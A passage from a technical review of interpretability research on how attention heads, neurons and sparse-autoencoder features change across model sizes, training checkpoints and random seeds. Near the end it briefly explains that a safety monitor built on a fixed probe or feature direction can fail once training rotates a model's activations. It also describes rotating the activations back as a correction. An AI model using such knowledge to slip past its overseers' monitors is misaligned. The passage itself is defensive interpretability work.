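The type of attention predicted these numbers better than size did. Pythia-160M lost its facts only after Venkatesh had disabled 135 of its 144 heads, while one ablation was enough in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. (Pythia-160M's result for random tokens means little, because it did much worse than chance before any ablation.)

Size still mattered within Qwen2.5. Disabling attention in the first layer reduced factual accuracy by 36% in the smallest model, but by 97% and 93% in the two larger ones. The most important head for facts was in layer 4 of the smallest model and in layer 0, the first layer, of the others. For indirect objects, it moved from layer 23 to layer 0. Venkatesh describes this as a phase transition between 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, but three sizes are too few to show how sudden the change is. The paper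 is also inconsistent about the number of ablations for factual recall in the smallest model, giving eight in one place and one in another.

The contrast between the families is also less clear than it looks in the table. In Qwen2.5, each ablation removes a set of keys and values shared by six or seven heads, so it disables them all. That is more than the two to five heads that had to be ablated in Pythia for indirect objects. The gap in the last row is too large for this to explain, but it depends on which facts are tested. For the wider set of facts that Pythia-6.9B could recall, four ablations were enough instead of 93.

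The same group of first-layer heads was also critical for both indirect objects and facts in the two larger Qwen models. The group may do a basic job that nearly all text requires. If so, disabling it would ruin performance on many tasks and reveal little about how the model recalls facts. Venkatesh disabled other heads as a control, but that doesn't rule this out. Testing the damaged models on unrelated text would help. The two families also differ in training data and tokenization, and Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models trained with and without sharing.

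These results are compatible with those of Tigges and colleagues, who asked whether the same types of head work together in the same order. Venkatesh asked where the critical heads are and how many a model can lose. The answers changed between model families and, in Qwen2.5, between sizes. A tool that monitored factual recall at layer 4 in the smallest Qwen model would be monitoring the wrong layer in the next size up.

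## Neurons that matter at one stage of training and not at another

Attention heads in the Pythia models swapped roles during training while the procedure they jointly carried out stayed much the same. Individual neurons can also gain and lose importance. A well-studied example is the class-selective neurons of image classifiers, which respond mainly to one category, such as dogs. In most layers of one widely used classifier, these neurons seem to matter mainly at the very start of training, though researchers once considered them key to understanding how networks work.

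### Class-selective neurons in image classifiers

The interest in such neurons comes partly from neuroscience, where recording from single cells was long the standard way to study the brain. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether artificial networks need them. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

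where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the category that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. If a neuron averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else, its selectivity is 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to every category scores 0, and one that responds to a single category scores 1.

Earlier studies had ablated selective neurons in finished networks, with conflicting results. Ablation can mislead here because several neurons may do the same job, so that removing one has little effect. It also can't show whether a network has to learn selective neurons in the first place, since the network it tests has already been trained with them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

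$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \, \overline{SI}$$

Here $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity across the network. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one promotes it.

Discouraging selectivity did surprisingly little harm to accuracy. In the network ResNet18, it raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6% while average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Reducing selectivity further, to 0.12, left accuracy close to the original 51.6%. In a smaller network, selectivity could fall by a factor of about 20 while accuracy fell by about 2%. Promoting selectivity reduced ResNet18's accuracy even at the weakest setting. The most selective combination of neurons that Leavitt and Morcos could find also became less selective, so the selectivity had not simply moved from single neurons into combinations of them.

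These results don't explain why networks develop selective neurons at all. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for the answer by measuring selectivity as they trained a larger network, ResNet-50, for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

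In the three groups of early and middle layers, ablating the most selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later, although the trend was less clear in one group. Ablating random neurons did about the same damage throughout training. It was also more harmful than ablating selective neurons at every epoch, so the selective neurons were never the most important ones in these layers. In the last group of layers, selective neurons mattered throughout training.

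Ranadive and colleagues found stronger evidence by discouraging selectivity in the early and middle layers at different points in training. When they did this from the start, the network ended up clearly less accurate. When they waited until epoch 5, it did almost as well as a network trained normally, and waiting just one epoch was enough. When they started at the beginning but stopped after a few epochs, the network slowly recovered over more than 20 further epochs.

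They suggest that selective neurons give the network a crude shortcut early in training, when early and late layers represent images in similar ways and late layers may be able to use category signals directly from early ones. As the layers become more specialised, the shortcut would stop being useful, but some selective neurons would remain. This is speculation, but the experiments do show that the finished network can do without much of the selectivity it needed during training. Studying only the finished network would not reveal that earlier need.

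### How Wilam identified the neurons for a piece of Python

The image experiments measured how selective neurons were on average, but did not track which neurons responded to a given category from one checkpoint to the next. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) tracked these changes for 169 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop and the function `len`, in OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 147,456 neurons in 24 layers. Wilam examined 35 checkpoints between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion training tokens. The first 20 were 1,000 training steps apart, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was constant throughout.

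A neuron might respond to the word "for" without responding to loops. Wilam therefore used two sets of prompts for each construct. In set A, the word had its usual role, as in `for x in range(n):`. In set B, it appeared somewhere else, such as in a comment, a piece of quoted text or a longer name. Each neuron's score was the difference between its average activations on the two sets:

$$c_i = \operatorname{mean}_A(z_i) - \operatorname{mean}_B(z_i), \qquad z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

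Here $x_i$ is the neuron's activation at the construct's first token, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation at similar positions in ordinary code. A score of 2 means the construct raises the activation by two standard deviations more than the word alone does. The 5% of neurons with the highest scores, 7,373 in all, are the construct's carriers.

Even if the model had not changed, some carriers would differ between two measurements because new prompts would put different neurons above the cutoff. To measure this noise, Wilam generated every set of prompts twice, keeping the basic code structures but changing their surroundings, such as variable names. At any trained checkpoint, the two versions agreed on about 84% of the carriers, so noise alone produced about 16% turnover. Wilam subtracted this from the turnover between checkpoints to separate sampling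 error from real change, which most studies of individual neurons don't do.

The choice of prompts still affects which neurons count as carriers. In a companion paper, *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026), changing the mix of surrounding code moved the scores a median of 2.34 times as much as drawing new prompts from the same mix. The carriers are therefore specific to the kind of input tested, much like the labels of the BERT neurons. But the prompts were the same at every checkpoint, so differences in prompts can't explain the changes during training.

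### Loss, reliance and membership

Wilam measured three things, and each developed on a different timescale. The first was the model's loss at places where Python's grammar largely determines what comes next, such as the colon after `for x in y`. The prompts contain such places for only 16 of the 169 constructs. The loss there reached its floor within the first 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training. After that, it stayed flat in 20 of the 24 series of measurements and rose in the other 4. The model was still learning other things, as its loss on ordinary training text continued to fall.

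The second was how much the model relied on its current carriers. For the same 16 constructs, Wilam set the carriers' activations to zero and compared the rise in loss with the rise from removing random sets of the same size.

| | 4.19 billion tokens | 84 billion tokens | 2.03 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median extra loss from removing the carriers (nats) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 95% interval | 0.02 to 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
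| Constructs for which the carriers did more damage than the average random set | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Constructs for which they did more damage than every random set | 2 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

By the end of training, the right token was typically about a third less likely after removing the carriers than after removing a random set. Wilam concludes that reliance on the carriers grew until the end of training. The evidence for growth is stronger for the first 84 billion tokens than for the rest, because the last two intervals overlap almost completely and the counts of constructs did not change.

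The third measurement tracked which neurons belonged to the carrier sets of all 169 constructs, and membership never settled. Early in training, 54% of carriers differed between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, after allowing for noise. By 84 billion tokens, this had fallen to 19%. Turnover kept slowing after that, but towards the end of training, 30% of carriers still changed over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The result did not depend on the 5% cutoff, since Wilam tried six cutoffs, which gave sets of 744 to 14,424 neurons, and no construct settled under any of them.

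### Removing the old carriers

A change in which neurons are carriers might not matter much if a few stable neurons produced most of the effect and the rest merely responded. To test whether the old carriers still had a function, Wilam took the model at the end of training and removed the neurons that had been identified as carriers at 84 billion tokens. Only 14% of them were still carriers by then.

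Removing the old set of neurons raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing a random set, but the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.42, so the two effects could not be distinguished. Removing the old set also raised the loss by 0.28 nats less than removing the current carriers, with an interval that excluded zero. If a stable core of neurons had accounted for most of the effect, both the old set and the current carriers would have included it, and removing either should have raised the loss by a similar amount.

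This test covered only 14 constructs. For 4 of them, the old set did more damage than every random set, so some of the old neurons may have kept their function. But someone who used a list of carriers made at 84 billion tokens to edit the finished model would mostly change the wrong neurons.

### Could the test have detected settling?

Failing to find something is informative only if the test had enough statistical power, meaning it would probably have found the thing if it were there. Wilam's test counted a construct as settled once the share of carriers it kept between checkpoints rose above a threshold and stayed there.

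No construct passed the test for settling once Wilam corrected the rule to require a pass at different checkpoint spacings. The first version of the test had wrongly counted twelve constructs as settled at 1.53 trillion tokens. Sets of carriers overlap more when the checkpoints are closer together, and near the end of training the only later checkpoints available for comparison were close ones.

Changing a rule after seeing the data might make it too strict to detect anything. To check, Wilam altered the measured turnover figures so that a construct settled at a known point in training, and added realistic noise. The corrected rule found between 99.1% and 99.4% of abrupt settlings at every point tested, from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It also found at least 99.4% of gradual settlings up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 trillion or 1.5 trillion. It reported no settling in 338 tests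 on unaltered data.

The test therefore makes it very unlikely that the constructs settled abruptly within that range or gradually before about 500 billion tokens. It doesn't rule out that some were slowly settling later in training, which is a real possibility because turnover was still falling at the last checkpoint.

### Neurons that leave and return

A neuron that stopped being a carrier often became one again. Wilam counted about 18 million departures from a construct's set of carriers between neighbouring checkpoints, and in 57% of them the neuron later returned to the same set. Of the comparison neurons that were outside the set at the same moment, 17% later joined it. The typical absence lasted 10,000 steps.

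In 92.5% of departures, the neuron's score had fallen by more than the difference between its scores on the duplicate prompts. These neurons also returned at more than three times the comparison rate, which suggests that random variation around the cutoff does not explain the returns alone. Some of the difference in return rates is expected, because a recent carrier usually starts closer to the cutoff than a typical neuron outside the set. About a third of the departed neurons were still in the top 10%.

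The complete sets of neurons did not recur. For 167 constructs, the set at every checkpoint was most similar to the set at an adjacent checkpoint. Wilam infers that each construct has a lasting pool of suitable neurons and that the model uses a changing selection from it. The results rule out the possibility that the model switches back and forth between a few fixed sets.

Part of the change was a shift from representing the particular token towards representing its role as a loop. OpenCoder uses different tokens for an indented `for` and one at the start of a line. At the first checkpoint, the carriers for the two versions had 44% of the overlap that the noise allowed, and by the end they had 59%.

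### Reports of neurons that persist

Nandan and colleagues found neurons to be much more stable. Most of the universal neurons they followed in GPT-2 models stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next, including more than 90% of those in the last two layers. But a neuron could change what it responds to and still count as universal at both checkpoints, as long as another model had a matching neuron each time.

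Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used a stricter test and found that neurons persisted. They followed subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M. The models had learned the task by step 2,000 of 143,000, but the number of neurons needed to account for half of the effect kept shrinking after that. In Pythia-1B, 21 neurons at the subject were enough at step 18,000, and 18 of these were still in the corresponding set at the end of training. But the leading attention head had changed, and many neurons that had worked with the old head now worked with the new one. A label such as "helps with agreement" would still be correct for these neurons, even though an earlier diagram of their connections would be out of date.

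The amount of turnover may also depend on the architecture. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the 1% of neurons most important for recalling 906 facts. In OLMo-7B, an ordinary model, the Jaccard index between consecutive checkpoints' sets never exceeded 10.2% and fell to 4.9%. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model whose layers each contain 64 small networks and send each token through only eight of them, it eventually reached 44.2%. But the two models also differ in depth, training data and length of training, so the comparison can't show that the experts caused the greater overlap.

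*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) studies features that a separate network learns from several checkpoints at once. Some features persisted and became more important for grammar, while others disappeared. In Pythia-1B, early features often detected particular pieces of words, and later ones detected broader groups, such as plural nouns for people. New features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off, so the model's features were still changing even then.

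Wilam reconciles these reports by pointing out that a few dozen neurons chosen for their effect on one task may persist while a set of thousands, chosen for how strongly they respond, keeps changing. In Wilam's view, the information that the rest of the model can read consolidates, but the neurons that carry it do not. This is plausible, but nobody has applied both kinds of measurement to the same model. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since even Wilam's sets of 744 neurons did not settle. A direct test would choose a few dozen neurons in OpenCoder by their effect on its predictions and follow them through the same checkpoints.

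### Representational drift in the brain

Neuroscientists have found a similar pattern in animals and call it representational drift. In a study summarised in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026), Driscoll and colleagues recorded neurons in the parietal cortex of mice that had already learned to run a maze almost perfectly. Over days and weeks, the neurons gradually changed which places in the maze they responded to. Decoders, which are much like probes, worked less and less well on recordings from later days. Researchers have since seen drift in several other brain areas, although *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (2022) notes counterexamples.

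The title of the 2026 paper suggests that some drift in animals may arise because they sample the same scene differently at different times. That can't explain the drift in OpenCoder, which received identical prompts at every checkpoint.

Behaviour can stay the same while the neurons behind it change, and *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) demonstrates one way this can happen in a model network. Performance stayed good while the weights that read a drifting layer kept adjusting to it, but became much worse when the researchers froze those weights and let the layer drift. A probe trained at one checkpoint is also frozen, so it can't adjust to later changes. Wilam's probes identified the constructs with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at three different checkpoints, but each checkpoint required a new probe. This shows that the information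 was still present at each checkpoint, but it doesn't show that an old probe would have found it.

Simulations also suggest why drift might continue after learning. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, trained a small network to predict what an agent moving along a corridor would see next. They added random noise to the training and continued long after the network had learned the task. They describe three overlapping phases:

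| Phase | Performance | Overall activity | Responses of individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Changes | Changes | Change |
| Directed drift | Stable | Changes | Change |
| Undirected drift | Stable | Stable | Change |

During directed drift, fewer neurons were active, but each carried more information about the agent's position. Data from four laboratories showed the same trend in the mouse hippocampus. Ratzon and colleagues compare the equally good solutions to the floor of a valley. Noise moves the network along the floor, tending towards wider stretches, where small disturbances do less harm. Under ordinary gradient descent without noise, the simulated network stopped changing once it had learned the task.

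OpenCoder partly resembles the second phase: for 148 of the 169 constructs, the neurons' response shrank over training, mostly while the measured loss was flat. But unlike the simulated network, OpenCoder was still learning other parts of its training text, which could also have moved the carriers.

### Possible causes of the drift

Neuroscientists have proposed many causes of drift. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) lists noisy learning among equivalent solutions, a slow shift towards sparser activity, new memories overwriting old ones, and random changes in the connections between neurons. *Stability through plasticity* (2025) argues that drift may even be useful because it can protect stored memories from interference caused by noise and further learning.

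Wilam considers five explanations for OpenCoder, some of which resemble these.

| Possible cause | Prediction | Result in OpenCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in training moves the weights in directions that don't affect the loss | Drift continues at a steady rate and is slower for common constructs | Drift slowed down, and common constructs drifted about as fast as rare ones |
| Newly learned constructs displace the old carriers | Turnover is higher where other carrier sets are growing | The link was very weak (rank correlation 0.09) |
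| Carriers broaden their response to related constructs | Neurons that leave a set respond more to related constructs | No such tendency remained after a correction for words shared between prompts |
| Many different sets of neurons can do the same job | The loss stays flat while carriers change, and departed neurons return | Both happened |
| Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, moves them even when there is nothing to learn | Weights shrink unless learning maintains them | Weights in the one layer measured grew by more than 80%, but the developers did not publish their decay setting |

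The fourth explanation fits best, but Wilam developed it after seeing the results. The earlier prediction was that the carriers would settle. The explanation also doesn't cover what moves the model from one interchangeable set to another, or why the movement slows down.

Noise could cause the movement. Wilam compared the changes in one layer's weights with a random walk, in which every step is independent. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved about 65% as far as such a walk early in training, but only 30% as far late in training. Noise may therefore be moving the model among equivalent solutions within a region that gradually shrinks, but the data don't show why it shrinks.

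The learning rate is an obvious possible cause of the turnover. In a separate branch of training, OpenCoder's developers gradually lowered the learning rate, and turnover slowed for all 169 constructs. But they changed the training data at the same time, so either change could be responsible. Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, and saving checkpoints early enough to see the first carriers form.

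## Feature dictionaries applied to another seed, checkpoint or subject area

Wilam tracked neurons, which are part of the model itself. Many researchers now track the features of a sparse autoencoder instead, which is a second, separately trained network. When the features seem to change from one setting to another, the cause may be either the model or the autoencoder.

### How researchers train a sparse autoencoder

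A sparse autoencoder works on activations from one place in a model. Its encoder converts an activation $h$ into a list of feature activations $z$, which is usually several times longer than $h$. Its decoder then uses $z$ to produce an approximation $\hat h$ of the original:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\, z + b_{\text{out}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a direction in the space of activations, and $z$ gives the amount of each direction to add. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey, give the standard loss that training minimises:

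$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\Big]$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second adds up the feature activations, so training pushes most of them to zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but that number stays the same when an activation changes slightly, so gradient descent can't be used to reduce it. Training could also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every feature activation and doubling the length of every direction. To prevent this, researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. A popular variant called TopK has no activation penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations.

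The method rests on the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction, and uses only a few at a time. If that is right, a sparse dictionary might recover the directions. However, the loss measures only how accurate and sparse the reconstruction is, so it does not favour a dictionary that matches how the model works over another that scores equally well. The features are still easily taken for the model's own, because they are often easy to name and nobody chose them in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) quotes the hope that researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and perhaps check that the model will never lie.

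### A new seed for the autoencoder

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different random starting weights. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features. An algorithm paired every feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

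The first two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M, and on average about 35% of the features in each of the nine had no match in any of the others. The language model was the same within each comparison, so all of this variation came from the autoencoders.

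Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). Its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but anyone who trained only one autoencoder would have missed features like this one.

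The overlap also depends on how researchers train the autoencoder. It was higher with smaller dictionaries, longer training and the standard loss than with large TopK dictionaries, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported more than 90%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of tests on Gemma-2 2B, the share of features that closely matched those from the large run rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the large run, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

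Training on more data may not make dictionaries from different runs match. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs with different amounts of data will eventually produce matching dictionaries, but only if training finds the best possible dictionary and every equally good dictionary has the same features. They also cite research in which the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction and lay within small subspaces that recurred between runs. Two runs might therefore find the same plane but different feature directions within it. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations, and to report how stable it is across seeds.

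### Features in untrained networks

Even an untrained model can yield plausible features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version was the checkpoint from step 0, before any training. As a control, they also gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that a repeated token had a different input each time.

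A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples were tokens that activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. Features from the random versions of the smallest models scored worse.

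The features themselves were different, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If a share $p_i$ of it falls on token $i$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. In the random networks they mostly responded to one token or a few, however deep the layer. A random network still gives each word a consistent representation, and "responds to the word *percent*" is an accurate description of a feature whether or not the model has learned anything.

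Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average description score can't show that autoencoders find something real in trained models. They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing real. The same scores would be a poor way to follow a model through training, because they could be high both at step 0 and at the end, which could be mistaken for stability even though the model learned everything it knows in between.

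### Whether a question has an answer

A researcher can also keep the model and dictionary fixed and change the subject area. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model has enough information to answer a question. They used ready-made dictionaries with about 131,000 features. They ran the usual search on 2,000 questions about short passages from the SQuAD dataset, picking the single features that best separated the two labelled classes.

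On new SQuAD questions, the best features from layer 31 were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for an ordinary linear probe. Heindrich and colleagues then tried four other kinds of question:

- **Short passages in the style of SQuAD.** A few of the features did as well as the probe.
- **Equations, some with an unknown variable.** Several features did well, and so did the probe.
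- **The ages of celebrities and of unknown people.** A few features did fairly well, but the probe did badly.
- **Yes-or-no questions about a passage.** The features did badly.

At layer 20, the features chosen on SQuAD generally did worse, especially on celebrities. That layer did contain good features for the celebrities, the equations and the yes-or-no questions, but the search on SQuAD had not picked them. Since neither the model nor the dictionary had changed, the problem was how the features were chosen. Similarly, the role-play data for deception probes contained a direction that transferred well, but ordinary training missed it.

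It is less clear that any one feature works for all five kinds of question. Combining several features raised accuracy on SQuAD, but did no better elsewhere than the best single feature. Features found by searching on the yes-or-no questions instead transferred considerably worse. The unanswerable questions in that set came from pairing a passage with a question about a similar passage, so they covered only one way a question can lack an answer.

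### Text written by the model itself

The text used to train the autoencoder may also matter. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that dictionaries are unstable partly because researchers train them on text unlike the model's own training data. They had each model write at least about 100 million tokens from an empty prompt, trained two autoencoders with different seeds on that text, and counted the features both found. They then repeated the training and counting with other text.

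| Model | Shared features, model's own text | Shared features, other text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 71.5% | 61.1% to 71.4% (three sets of instructions) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 29.1% | 12.8% to 22.3% (three sets of instructions) |
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 52.1% and 54.1% (two web collections) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.2% | 57.8% and 57.9% (web) |
| Gemma-2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% and 42.3% (web) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.4% | 22.2% and 22.5% (web) |
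| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 9.4% and 10.7% (web) |

Dictionaries trained on a model's own text had more stable features across seeds than dictionaries trained on instructions, although two of the three differences for Pythia-1.4B are tiny. The model's own text also worked better than text written by a Pythia model of another size, but ordinary web text was usually at least as good. Cho and colleagues think the generated text was too narrow, since the first words of the Llama-3.1-8B samples covered only about 10% of that model's vocabulary. Each stability figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so the small differences may be noise.

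Cho and colleagues call a feature "fake" if it is active on more than 10% of random token strings. Training dictionaries on text generated by the model itself reduced the share of fake features in five of seven models, but not in the two Pythia models. In 12 of 18 comparisons, classifiers built on these dictionaries were also more accurate than classifiers built on dictionaries trained on web text. Self-generated text may therefore help keep artefacts out of a dictionary, but it doesn't make the features repeatable. In Llama-3.1-8B, about nine in ten features still changed with the seed.

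### An early dictionary applied to a late checkpoint

In all these experiments the trained model stayed the same or gave way to a random one. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied an autoencoder trained at step 3,000 of Pythia-70M to the model's activations at step 143,000, the end of training. McCann scored the result by explained variance, which compares the autoencoder's errors with those of a constant guess:

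$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The autoencoder scored 0.907 at its own checkpoint and −0.86 at the late one, much worse than guessing the average. One possible explanation is that the model had replaced nearly all of its features.

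But a rotation can cause the same failure. Suppose activations consist of two numbers, and an early checkpoint represents text about cats as $(3, 0)$ and text about dogs as $(0, 3)$. A dictionary with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ reconstructs both perfectly. Suppose further training then rotates the space by 180 degrees, so that cats become $(-3, 0)$ and dogs $(0, -3)$. The old encoder replaces negative numbers with zeros, so it gives $(0, 0)$ for both, with a total squared error of $9 + 9 = 18$. Predicting the average of the two points, $(-1.5, -1.5)$, for both gives an error of only $4.5 + 4.5 = 9$. The explained variance is therefore $1 - 18/9 = -1$.

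Cats and dogs are still the same distance apart, and rotating the activations back by 180 degrees would make the old dictionary work perfectly. A quarter turn could be more misleading, because it could move cats to $(0, 3)$, which the old dictionary would label as dogs.

The rotation need not affect the model's output either. If a later layer multiplies the activation by weights $W$, and $R$ is the rotation, then

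$$W h = (W R^\top)(R h)$$

because $R^\top R$ is the identity. The layer computes the same result as long as its weights have turned along with the activations. An autoencoder trained earlier has not turned with them.

McCann looked for such a rotation by running the same text through both checkpoints and finding the $R$ that brought the late activations closest to the early ones. After this correction, the early autoencoder's score on the late checkpoint rose from −0.86 to 0.73. By McCann's measure, the rotation was about half as large as those between Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds, which were statistically indistinguishable from random rotations.

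The correction left 27% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9% at the original checkpoint, so something other than a rotation had also changed. The result comes from one pair of checkpoints and one layer, and McCann calls it a single data point. In a tiny model trained on brackets, an autoencoder from one late checkpoint still scored 0.90 or more at a later one without correction. The failure in Pythia-70M may therefore have occurred because the first checkpoint was so early in training.

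A high score after rotation is also limited evidence that features are preserved, because an autoencoder can score well on data that matches only the mean and covariance of the real activations. In the bracket model, random noise of this kind scored between 0.94 and 0.98. A stronger test is to check whether each feature is active on the same text as before. McCann did this between seeds of Pythia-70M and found that rotation raised the average correlation from less than 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, but many features still behaved differently.

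### One dictionary for a whole training run

Another approach is to train a single dictionary on activations from every checkpoint and then freeze it. Du, Tang and colleagues did this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as it trained on mathematics problems, with a reward for each correct answer in the required format. They used 13 checkpoints, including the original model. Each feature kept the same direction throughout, so they could measure its drift as the change in its average activation from the first checkpoint to the last.

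The model changed gradually, mostly in its late layers. About ten features accounted for much of the change. Those that became more active responded to things like arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas, while some of those that became less active responded to the content of the problems. The set of active features slowly diverged from the original set, and the Jaccard index between the two was 0.716 at the end.

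Du and colleagues also checked that the growing features affected the model's answers. Adding those features' directions to the original model's activations raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after the reinforcement learning (17.5%). The share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%, so much of the apparent gain in mathematics was a gain in formatting.

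The dictionary left 52% of the variance unexplained at the start and 54% at the end, so a worsening fit is unlikely to have caused the drift. But the dictionary can't show what happened in the unexplained part. When Du and colleagues trained other types of autoencoder, the growing features in the sparse ones matched only loosely, with a similarity of about 0.30 compared with 0.05 for random directions. The shift towards formatting appeared with every type, so it is a more reliable finding than the list of features.

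A fixed dictionary would also misdescribe a feature that rotated to a new direction, showing it as one feature fading and another taking its place. This is probably a smaller problem for a short reinforcement learning run than for the 140,000 steps in McCann's comparison.

### A stable probe for arithmetic mistakes

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, used probes to follow a similar kind of training. They took problems that OLMo-2-1B had solved correctly and inserted a mistake into an early step of the working, for example by adding 3 to a number. They then used a probe to detect the mistake from the activations at a later step. Its AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a range smaller than the measurement's margin of error. They also tested every layer at five of the checkpoints, and the scores were stable in all but one layer.

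To check that their method could detect a change, Bangera and Gupta trained another probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones. It scored 0.93 on activations at the final answer but close to chance on activations at the intermediate steps, so training had changed how the model represented its final answer.

They suggest that a mistake detector trained on the original model should keep working throughout this training. That is plausible, since a probe could hardly distinguish early activations from late ones at the relevant steps. But like Wilam, they seem to have fitted a new probe at each checkpoint, and they didn't report testing an old probe on a later checkpoint. All 13 checkpoints came from after the reinforcement learning had begun, so they didn't include the original model.

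### Separating changes in the model from changes in the tool

Comparing dictionaries from two checkpoints requires a baseline, which is the overlap between two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint. If two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint share 42% of their features, a 42% overlap between an early and a late checkpoint is no evidence that the model changed. Wilam's duplicate prompts provided the same kind of baseline for neurons.

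The tool can also make features look more stable than they are. Paulo and Belrose describe a study that successfully matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. They learned from the developers that every autoencoder in the collection it used had started from the same random seed, which probably accounts for some of the agreement. McCann found that more than 99% of features in the middle layers of different Pythia-70M seeds had a partner with a similarity above 0.5, but an autoencoder from one seed still failed on the activations of another, so similar directions in two dictionaries don't show that either dictionary would work on the other model.

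If an old probe or dictionary fails on a new checkpoint and a newly trained one succeeds, the information is still there but the old tool can no longer extract it. Whether that counts as a change in the model depends on the choice of $F$. Rotating the activations changes $F$ if $F$ is the direction that a safety monitor uses, and the monitor will fail, but it doesn't change $F$ if $F$ is the arrangement of the activations relative to one another.

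Someone who runs such a monitor could try rotating the new model's activations back before reading them. This takes one matrix multiplication, but fitting the rotation requires running the same text through both the old and new models. McCann leaves open whether the method works in models with more than 10 billion parameters.

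## What could justify carrying a finding to an untested setting

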